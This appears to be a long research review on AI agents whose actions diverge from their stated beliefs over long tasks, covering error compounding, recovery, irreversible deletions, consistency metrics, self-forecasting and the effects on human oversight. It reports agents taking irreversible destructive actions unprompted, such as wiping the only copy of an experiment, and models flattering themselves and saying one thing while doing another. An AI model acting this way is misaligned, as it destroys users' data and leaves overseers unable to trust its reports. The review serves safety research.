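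Claude did too little in its run on seed 1. The port was congested from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. Claude noticed the port trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it still ordered nothing by sea because it had 104 units in transit and expected them between weeks 23 and 25. It went four weeks in a row without stock, at a cost of $660–823 per week. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port had cleared.

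DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure in one scenario. It diagnosed the closure correctly, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in extra units, and ordered another 80 units with 117 already in transit. In week 6 it noted that the canal was reopening, but by then it couldn't cancel the orders or recover the fees. Its belief about the closure was right throughout, but the costs of its reaction continued long after the closure ended, and its skill for the run was −1.45.

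Deb and Krishnan call such failures a knowing-doing gap, but not all of them are strictly mismatches between belief and action. Claude's decision in week 22 followed from its stated belief that four to five weeks of stock were on the way. Its mistake was to count on those shipments while also believing that the port was blocked, which is closer to belief incoherence. The oracle is also given the exact probabilities of disruptions beginning and ending, whereas the models got only a description in words. Some of the lost skill may therefore come from lacking information about how long congestion usually lasts.

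GPT-5.4 never ordered an inspection in 63% of the scenarios with serious quality problems, although it named those problems in its rationales. Some of this inaction may have been sensible. An inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of the defective units in a shipment. At the worst defect rate, 6%, a shipment of 20 units has 1.2 defective units on average, of which an inspection would rescue 0.84. Each rescued unit saves $15 in repairs and at most $20 from a missed sale, so inspecting a shipment of that size would save at most about $29, less than the inspection costs.

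The benchmark also reports that the importer ran short in 24–34% of the weeks when the model had correctly named a disruption, and in 34–43% of such weeks in scenarios with a long port blockage. These rates don't by themselves show that mismatches build up, because they are confounded by severity. For every model, shortages were roughly twice as common in weeks with a correctly named disruption as in weeks when the model missed one, probably because severe disruptions are both easier to notice and harder to withstand. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier. And Claude had its highest average skill, 0.70, in the scenarios with long blockages.

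Each model played each scenario only once, so we don't know how much the scores depend on luck. The benchmark also covers one product, one industry and one prompt. Its results are good evidence that an agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still handle it badly for weeks, but they don't show whether one bad order makes the next more likely.

*STOCKTAKE* summarises two other simulated businesses in which agents got worse over time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents running a vending machine over about 2,000 messages eventually stopped behaving coherently, and a full context window wasn't the cause. In *RetailBench*, only a few models kept a supermarket going for 180 days. Neither benchmark graded the agents' stated beliefs, so we can't tell how many of these failures were mismatches.

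### What a 2% rate means over 50 steps

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a mismatch at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over *n* steps,

chance of at least one mismatch = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

which comes to 64% for 50 steps. If the agent undoes nine mismatches in ten before they do any harm, the rate of uncorrected ones falls to 0.2% per step, and the chance of at least one falls to about 10%. If the mismatches instead all occur in the same 2% of tasks, then 98% of tasks have none, however long they are.

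| Steps in the task | Independent, none undone | Independent, nine in ten undone | All in the same 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% | 2% |

In every column, the agent averages one mismatch per 50 steps. When the mismatches are concentrated in a few tasks, those tasks have one at every step. Knowing that an agent acts against its beliefs 2% of the time is therefore little help in predicting how many of its tasks will go wrong. That also depends on whether the mismatches are independent, whether the agent recovers from them, and whether they can be undone.

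The studies below test these assumptions on errors in general. They don't compare an agent's reports with its actions, so applying their results to mismatches is an extrapolation.

### Whether the failure rate stays constant

If steps are independent and equally risky, an agent should be as likely to fail late in a task as early on. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that agents roughly follow this pattern. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, on 170 tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. With a constant failure rate, an agent has a half-life *h*, and

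success rate on a task of length *t* = (½)^(*t*/*h*)

where a task's length is the time a person needs for it. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the pattern to suggest that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any failure is fatal, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

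Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

success rate = exp[−(*t*/λ)^κ]

in which the failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimate was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this result and gave up the constant rate. If the failure rate really falls, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes steadily safer, which is the opposite of what premise 3 suggests.

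But these curves can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half had a half-life of 100 minutes, with a constant failure rate within each task, the overall failure rate per minute would still drop by about four-fifths over the first 100 minutes, because almost all attempts at the harder tasks would already have failed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind Hamilton and METR fitted are always compatible with a failure rate that rises within every task.

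Running the same task several times gives better information about whether failures are independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that an agent's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Failures therefore cluster by task. If mismatches do too, applying an average rate to every step overstates how many tasks they affect.

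Zhao also used the repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. The rate showed no sign of falling, and it appeared to rise for several of the stronger models. But the estimate assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one.

Zhao tested this assumption and found that it can fail. Qwen3-8B had to carry out a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result and the next two numbers from a pair of lists. It got all 24 steps right in 87% of 800 runs of a 24-step task, but in only 72% of 800 runs when the same 24 steps began a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

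These were arithmetic puzzles, and agents' tasks may not behave the same way. Even so, an error rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones. The best models closely followed stated payoffs in Smolin and Wilder's one-off decisions, but we can't calculate their mismatch rate on a long task by assuming the one-off rate holds at every step.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same arithmetic and draw a more hopeful conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the agent never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete without error with probability *s* is about

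ln *s* / ln *p*

A small improvement in accuracy at each step can greatly extend how long an agent can work without a mistake. An agent has about an even chance of completing 34 steps without a mistake at 98% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%.

In their experiments, though, accuracy didn't stay constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. These models had to answer without reasoning first.

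To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even when it was very large. They call this self-conditioning. The likely reason is that models learn to predict what comes next, and mistakes are usually followed by more mistakes. An agent that has already deleted several files it rated at 30% might likewise treat those deletions as a precedent, though the experiment didn't test this.

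The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. This may be because they didn't refer back to those answers, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the conversation. An agent clearing a disk would find it harder to ignore its earlier steps, because it has to keep track of what it has already done.

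Real agents also make errors in clusters. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, and 40.4% were wrong after an incorrect one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

If 40.4% of wrong steps are followed by another, the average unbroken run of wrong steps lasts only about 1.7 steps. In computer use, the average is about 2.4. For a given number of errors, clustering also leaves fewer tasks with any. However, each label covers only one step, so a correct step after an error doesn't mean that the agent has repaired the damage.

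A cluster of errors doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because errors would cluster in harder tasks and harder parts of tasks anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this problem with most of the evidence on long tasks. In one of its examples, an agent built on GPT-4 eventually completed 90.5% of its code edits, but only 57.2% of those that had failed once. The failure may have made the agent worse, or the edits that failed may have been harder. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves.

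Rahman and colleagues also had a model classify each mistake as new or caused by an earlier one. It classified 69% of reasoning mistakes as new, but only 35% of action mistakes. Many wrong actions may therefore follow from an earlier false assumption, in which case they matched the agent's beliefs.

### How often agents recover

An agent is likely to undo fewer than nine in ten of its errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the errors in the main set of computer tasks and 32.8% of those in the web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%, so the rate seems to be improving.

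If 2% of steps contain a mismatch, a recovery rate of 54.8% would leave a 36% chance of at least one uncorrected mismatch in 50 steps. With a recovery rate of 32.8%, the chance would be 49%. Recovering from only some errors may not help much. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they recovered from none.

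Some mistakes are much harder to recover from. In the long, multi-program tasks studied in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), most failures came from high-level decisions that produced no error message. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the last step. When the researchers had agents resume from a point where they had already gone wrong, GPT-5.5 rescued 21.7% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.8 rescued 23.7%. These rates are lower than those of Duan and colleagues, probably in part because they cover only runs that were heading for failure. Small models recover poorly even from ordinary errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps.

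Feedback makes a large difference to whether agents recover from a mistake. Across all the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents completed the task after a first mistake 30.5% of the time. In software engineering they did so 72% of the time because a failing test usually exposed the mistake, even though the agents' own reasoning did not identify it in 76% of cases. In computer use the agents usually noticed the mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks.

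If an agent deletes a file despite estimating a 30% chance that it is the only copy, it gets no error message, because the command works as intended. Such mismatches are therefore likely to resemble the silent mistakes more than the failed tests. Unlike with a false belief, however, the agent already has the estimate it needs to recognise the mistake.

Recovery is also a race against time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a simple model in which an error leaves a run contaminated but not yet lost. Suppose that at each later step the agent has a chance *r* of repairing the error, and there is a chance *b* that the damage becomes permanent. Then

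share of errors repaired in time = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

If *b* is 5% per step, the agent needs a 45% chance of repair at every step to save nine runs in ten. If the damage is immediately permanent, no repair rate is high enough.

### Deletions and other permanent steps

In the stock-ordering task, a larger order one week can partly offset one that was too small the week before, so mismatches in opposite directions tend to cancel. Mistakes with files are less symmetrical. An agent that keeps a file it should have deleted can delete it later and has lost only some disk space, but if it deletes the only copy of a file it should have kept, being more careful with later files won't recover it.

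*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. Listing a directory changes nothing, so it needs no undoing. Moving a file to another folder has an exact inverse. Other actions have no inverse, but the agent can compensate for them with extra work, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email. Actions in the last group, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no remedy.

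Suppose the agent clearing disk space considers 50 old files, one per step. In 2% of cases it deletes a file that it thinks has a 30% chance of being the only copy, and 30% of those files are the only copy. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.6% per file and 26% over the whole job (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). Improving the agent's ability to recover files doesn't reduce this figure, which includes only deletions of files with no other copy.

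Changing the tool would reduce the harm from a mistaken deletion. If the delete command moved files to a folder that the system emptied after a month, the agent or its user would have a month to notice the mistake. *Revisable by Design* goes further and argues that only better tools, not a better model or prompt, can reduce the harm from irreversible actions. That is right about actions the agent has already taken, but an agent whose actions matched its beliefs more often would take fewer wrong ones.

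When a mistake happens can matter as much as whether it happens. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds this assumption into a score for how well a model sticks to a correct answer when a user repeatedly challenges it. Each round counts for less than half as much as the one before, so a single early slip lowers the score more than all the later ones together. This weighting would suit an agent that deletes an important file at the start of a project, but it would be too harsh on one that makes an early mistake and easily reverses it.

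Rahman and colleagues describe a real run much like the disk-space example. An agent building a software project ran out of disk space, so it cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. Across all the runs, they found 65 unsafe actions. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk. We therefore can't tell whether these agents acted against their own estimates, held false ones, or never made an estimate.

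## Whether a mismatch makes an agent hard to predict

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that mismatches make an agent's behaviour hard to predict. Whether they do depends on what an observer has to go on. Someone who wants to know what the agent clearing disk space will do next could look at:

- its reported beliefs about each file, together with the stated payoffs
- its past decisions about similar files on the same system
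- its scores on a fixed set of test tasks
- its own forecast of whether it will do the job correctly

Mismatches make reported beliefs a worse guide by definition. They needn't affect the rest.

### Steady and erratic mismatches

Suppose the agent reviews 100 files and reports a 5% risk for ten of them, 15% for another ten, and so on up to 95%. The payoffs justify deleting a file only if the risk is below 10%, so an observer who relies on the reports will expect ten deletions. But the agent deletes all 50 files it rates below 50%, so the observer is wrong about 40 of them. Someone who had watched the agent work through an earlier batch would have noticed the real cut-off and could predict all 100 decisions correctly.

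Suppose instead that an agent has no fixed cut-off and acts against its belief on a random 40% of files. An observer who relies on its reports to predict its actions will again be wrong 40% of the time. Studying an earlier batch doesn't help this time, because the mismatches are random and no other method predicts better than relying on the reports.

The two agents have the same rate of mismatch, but only the erratic one is hard to predict from its record. Much of the evidence so far points to steady mismatches. The models that bet against their forecasts mostly chose the same side under both payoff rules. Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' decisions from a latent belief. Llama's preference for the letter A in the two-move game would be obvious from its past moves.

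Building a record can do damage, though. Unless the observer tests the agent on copies of the disk, the agent has to delete files it should have kept before anyone can learn its cut-off.

### Two agents that fail equally often

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, calculate error-incoherence from a model's bias, the steady part of its error, and its variance, the part that changes between runs:

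error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals are sums over all the tasks.

Take two agents that each repeat the same 100 tasks many times and fail 20% of the time. Agent A always fails the same 20 tasks and always completes the other 80. Agent B has a 20% chance of failing any task. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then a task that an agent fails with probability *p* has

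error = *p*, bias² = *p*², variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

For Agent A, *p* is always 0 or 1, so the variance and error-incoherence are both zero. For Agent B, variance accounts for 0.16 of the 0.20 error, so the error-incoherence is 80%.

Either agent could be acting on its beliefs or against them. Suppose that each task is a decision about a file, and that a failure means deleting a file when the payoffs call for keeping it:

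| | Actions match beliefs | Actions contradict beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, on the 20 files it always gets wrong | Wrongly rates the risk at 2% every time, and deletes | Rates the risk at 30% every time, and deletes |
| Agent B, on any file | Rates the risk at 2% in a fifth of runs, and deletes in those | Rates the risk at 30% in every run, but deletes in a fifth of them |

Error-incoherence therefore does not measure belief-action inconsistency. It is more relevant to predicting an agent's results from its past actions. An observer with a long record of these 100 tasks could predict all of Agent A's results, but could predict Agent B's results only 80% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, Agent A is no easier to predict than Agent B unless the observer works out what Agent A's failures have in common.

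### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025. The tasks included software repairs, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt.

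In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall.

Averaging several attempts divided the variance by the number of attempts. If Agent B averaged ten, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.016 and its error-incoherence from 80% to 29%. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for agents, because they can't undo an action and try again. An agent could still average ten estimates of the risk before deciding whether to delete a file.

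Critics objected that the paper gives an ordinary word a technical meaning, then draws conclusions that fit only the ordinary one. People usually call an agent incoherent if it contradicts itself or has no stable goal. By the paper's measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question is perfectly coherent. A very accurate model can also be almost entirely incoherent. If an agent has the same chance *p* of failing every task, its error-incoherence is 1 − *p*, so an agent that fails 2% of the time scores 98%. This agent scores worse than Agent B but is much easier to predict, because anyone who expects it to succeed will be right 98% of the time.

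Hägele and colleagues have since revised the blog post that accompanies the paper. They now use the term "error incoherence", explain that it measures what errors look like and not how often they occur, and call its relationship with model intelligence "inconsistent". These changes largely address the complaint about the word. They still take the results as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal, and the critics' doubts about that inference remain.

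The other criticism is that the experiments don't establish why longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. Models reason for longer on harder questions, where their errors may vary more anyway. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had less consistent errors but similar accuracy. Critics replied that this could be a property of the questions rather than the models. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers plausible, while a long one could make any of them plausible.

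The paper doesn't investigate the mechanism, so this explanation remains open. One of its results suggests that length isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. The correlation matters more than the cause for prediction, so an observer who sees an agent reason for an unusually long time has grounds to expect that another run would turn out differently.

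### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.) Each agent did every task five times, and the researchers calculated twelve metrics:

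| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, similar use of resources |
| Robustness | Coping with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, telling successes from failures, and a score that combines them |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

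If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *s*, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*s* − 1)²

which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it does each half the time. This score gives a better idea of predictability than error-incoherence does, because it rewards an agent for rarely failing. The table adds an Agent C, which has a 2% chance of failing any task.

| | Failure rate | Error-incoherence | Outcome consistency | Results predictable from a long record |
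|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Agent B | 20% | 80% | 0.36 | 80% |
| Agent C | 2% | 98% | 0.92 | 98% |

With only five runs, luck raises the measured scores. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2, not 0.

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This comparison is a little unfair to the newer models because most models, old and new, already coped well with tool faults and changed formats, so two of the three robustness metrics had little room to improve.

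Outcome consistency had room to improve but remained modest even in the latest models. This is surprising because greater accuracy can raise it considerably. Raising an agent's success rate on every task from 80% to 98%, for example, would raise its outcome consistency from 0.36 to 0.92. The most likely explanation is that newer models complete many of their newly learned tasks only some of the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

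The agents were more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. An observer could therefore predict that an agent will copy and delete files, but not which it will do first. The order matters when an agent is moving the only copy of a file to another disk, because deleting the original before copying it would lose the file.

The results show that agents behave somewhat erratically, but none of the twelve metrics compares an agent's action with its belief about the situation, so the results don't show that mismatches between the two are erratic.

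A more recent test suggests that the best models still vary between runs. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents analyse the same simulated financial data three times and reach a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time for Anthropic's Opus, and 15% and 20% for OpenAI's Sol and Terra. For the older Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed on 45% of the samples with no real effect and 15% of those with a small effect, which means two runs disagreed about 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

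### What test scores leave out

A score on a fixed test measures an agent's average success, which is the same for Agents A and B. An agent's actions can also vary widely from run to run without the score showing it. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two small open models do 50 clinical tasks five times each, with identical inputs. With an ordinary amount of randomness, Llama 3.1 8B placed medical orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it placed an order in some runs but not in others, and in 28 it changed a dose, a coded value or the substance to be tested for.

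In 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent failed every run, so its marks were perfectly consistent. Its orders still varied in 11 of the 21 tasks where it placed any, even with almost no randomness. The models were small and compressed, so these rates probably don't apply to the strongest models, but any test that records only pass or fail could hide the same kind of variation.

An agent's past actions may also be a poor guide to what it will do on a different task. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compared the behaviour of six agents across 9,191 attempts to repair software. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the agents built on Llama models scored 0.31–0.35 for repeated attempts at the same task but only 0.07–0.09 across different tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.81 across tasks, although it solved about the same share of them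 as the largest Llama agent (25% against 26%).

The size of the gap between the Llama agents and the rest is doubtful. The Llama agents shared a harness, which could explain some of it. The measure also compares which features of an attempt best predict its success, not the features themselves. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the features directly, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap disappeared.

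A record can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system may stop being valid whenever someone changes its model, prompt or tools. A developer who knows that an agent deletes files when the risk is below 50% would therefore need to recheck the cut-off after an update.

### Agents that overrate their chances

An agent's forecast of its own success can be wrong even when its actions match its beliefs. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine coding contracts. A model earned $1 for completing a contract and lost $1 for failing. Before deciding whether to accept each one, it estimated its chance of success. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them, but every model expected to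 complete more. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their main problem was overconfidence rather than a mismatch between beliefs and actions.

This finding is weaker than it sounds because the analysis allowed each model its own attitude to risk. With experience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while its estimates of its chances of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but a mismatch could produce much the same pattern if the model overstated its chances and acted on a lower estimate.

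Overconfidence persisted in later models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks and asked separate copies of the same model to forecast the results. The "discrimination" columns give the chance that a success received a higher forecast than a failure. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Forecast success, after the attempt | Actual success | Discrimination before the attempt | Discrimination after the attempt |
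|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

This overconfidence is consistent, so an observer can correct for it. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's forecasts and cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. A forecaster that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be well calibrated for GPT but wouldn't help an observer decide which results to check.

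Only Gemini's forecasts became more informative during a task, with discrimination rising from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at three-quarters. GPT's discrimination barely changed, and Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude's average forecast dropped from 58% to 17% over the same period, but it dropped slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had not improved on GAIA and had worsened in some of the newest models.

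Training can help an agent predict some of its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small Qwen agent for stating, at each step, an accurate probability that it would eventually succeed. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, its discrimination (how well these probabilities separated successes from failures) rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Some of that improvement came from simple cues, since a predictor using only the step number and output length did at least as well in two of the environments.

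In live runs, the trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. It was learning to foresee failures like Agent A's, which recur on the same tasks. Failures like Agent B's are harder to foresee, and if they are truly random, nobody can predict them before the run starts.

### Whether models foresee their own actions

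An observer might also ask an agent what it would do, for instance how often it would delete a file without checking for backups. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested such forecasts in nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback, exploiting flaws in a task's scoring and breaking a company's policy. They measured how often each of 12 model configurations did these things under different conditions, then compared the results with several kinds of forecast.

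| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's forecast, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
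| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

The models seem to have had little special knowledge of themselves. Their forecasts improved with more information, but an outsider made better use of the same record. The models' answers were also flattering. On harmful behaviours, a model's estimate for itself averaged 15 percentage points lower than its estimate for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B estimated that it would abandon a correct answer under pressure 0% of the time in every subject.

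Frontier models did not forecast their own behaviour significantly better than smaller ones, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier studies with more encouraging results. Several models predicted their own replies to hypothetical prompts fairly well, and models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same task. The models had to predict only their reply to a single prompt, which they may be able to work out on the spot. Predicting how often they will do something across many situations is harder. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on records of the models' own behaviour. The forecasts improved, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to act.

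No method predicted behaviour well on one of the two sets of tasks that tested whether tool-using agents followed a policy. The correlation was 0.11 for the models' own forecasts from the opening of each task, −0.09 for predictions from other models' behaviour and −0.12 for the outsider with the record. Behaviour varied widely between models, so knowing how AI agents usually act was little help. But the record came from other situations, so the result isn't evidence against predicting an agent from its past decisions in the same situation.

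## What a mismatch does to human oversight

According to Premise 5, mismatches weaken oversight. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026) divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. An overseer can rely on an agent's beliefs at each stage, by asking the agent beforehand what it would do, reading its reasoning while it works, and judging afterwards whether it knew what it was doing.

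### Asking beforehand

Suppose the user asks the agent clearing disk space whether it would delete a file that it thought 30% likely to be the only copy. It says no, which is the right answer if the payoffs justify deletion only below 10%. But when it clears the disk, it deletes every file it considers less than 50% likely to be the only copy. A user who relies on the agent's answer won't know its real cut-off, but one who first runs the agent on a copy of the disk can discover it by checking which files disappear.

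A trial run has to resemble the real job closely to predict how an agent will behave in it. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted their behaviour. They also measured how models behaved in newly written scenarios that resembled the real tests. Behaviour in these scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the real tests, although the correlation reached 0.56 on one set.

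The accuracy of a model's predictions about itself also depends on how the overseer asks. Models did better when asked which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour (a correlation of 0.22) than when asked to estimate their own rate from a description (0.04). A comparison may be easier to answer honestly because the model doesn't have to state how often it behaves badly. Even so, when models saw the exact test questions, other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did (0.24).

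### Tests of words against deeds

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared what 12 models, all now old, said with what they chose. Its Words and Deeds Consistency Test has 1,225 pairs of questions on opinions, ethical values, other values and economic theory. In one pair, the model says whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate, then plays a camp counsellor who must choose between an individual obstacle course and a team challenge. The score is the share of pairs in which the two answers match, and guessing would give 50%.

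GPT-4 Turbo scored 76% and Llama 3 70B Instruct 73%. The other ten models scored below 70%, including Llama 2 7B Chat at 49%. An overseer who predicted GPT-4 Turbo's choices from its stated views would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Having GPT-4 Turbo write down the belief behind its choice raised its score only to 79%, and doing so slightly lowered the scores of two of the five models tested this way.

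These pairs have no stated payoffs, so a failure to match isn't strictly a belief-action inconsistency. For example, a counsellor can value cooperation and still run an obstacle course. Matching answers don't prove a connection between beliefs and actions, because the questions on ethics and theory have right answers. A model that independently chose the right option 91% of the time on both kinds of question would match in 84% of pairs (0.91² + 0.09²), and GPT-4 Turbo's score on ethics was also 84%.

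Some models had hardly any preference to contradict. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B gave the options nearly the same probabilities in the question testing its words as in the one testing its deeds (a similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical), yet its answers matched only half the time. It probably rated the options about equally, so a tiny difference could change its choice. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity to 0.56 in the chat version.

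Xu and colleagues also trained models to reverse either their stated views or their choices. Whichever one they didn't train changed much less, and often in the wrong direction. A developer who trains an agent to say it never deletes a file without a backup may therefore get better answers from an agent that still deletes files much as it did before.

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) used the Trust Game, again with older models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Gemma 2 27B). Each model played 50 invented people who had $10 and could send some of it to a partner. The game tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers asked the models how traits such as age and education affect trust, then compared the answers with how much the invented people sent. The median rank correlation was between 0.40 and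 0.50 when the models knew the rules. This measure is rough because a trait with only two values, such as US citizenship, can only give a correlation of +1 or −1.

The models were also poor at judging how much a trait mattered. When they estimated the dollar amounts, all three overstated the share of variation due to openness to experience by 54–56 percentage points.

In a longer version, the models forecast their own payments over six rounds against a partner who always returned the same amount. The forecasts were mostly less accurate for later rounds, except for Llama 8B with the two more generous partners. If agents are similar, an agent's prediction at the start of a job of how it will handle the fiftieth file is less reliable than its prediction for the next one.

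### Trends that hide particular failures

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, propose a method called Latent Profiling. An agent's "latent profile" is its answers to short surveys about its opinion on a topic and its openness to persuasion, so it is closer to a reported belief than to the latent belief that Smolin and Wilder infer. The agents then discuss the topic in pairs, and another model scores how far they agree on a scale from 1 to 5. The current version of the study covers nine open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and tests six patterns that psychologists would expect in people:

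| Expected pattern | Models that showed it |
|---|---|
| Pairs with more different opinions agree less | 5 of 9 |
| Pairs that are more open to persuasion agree more | 7 of 9 |
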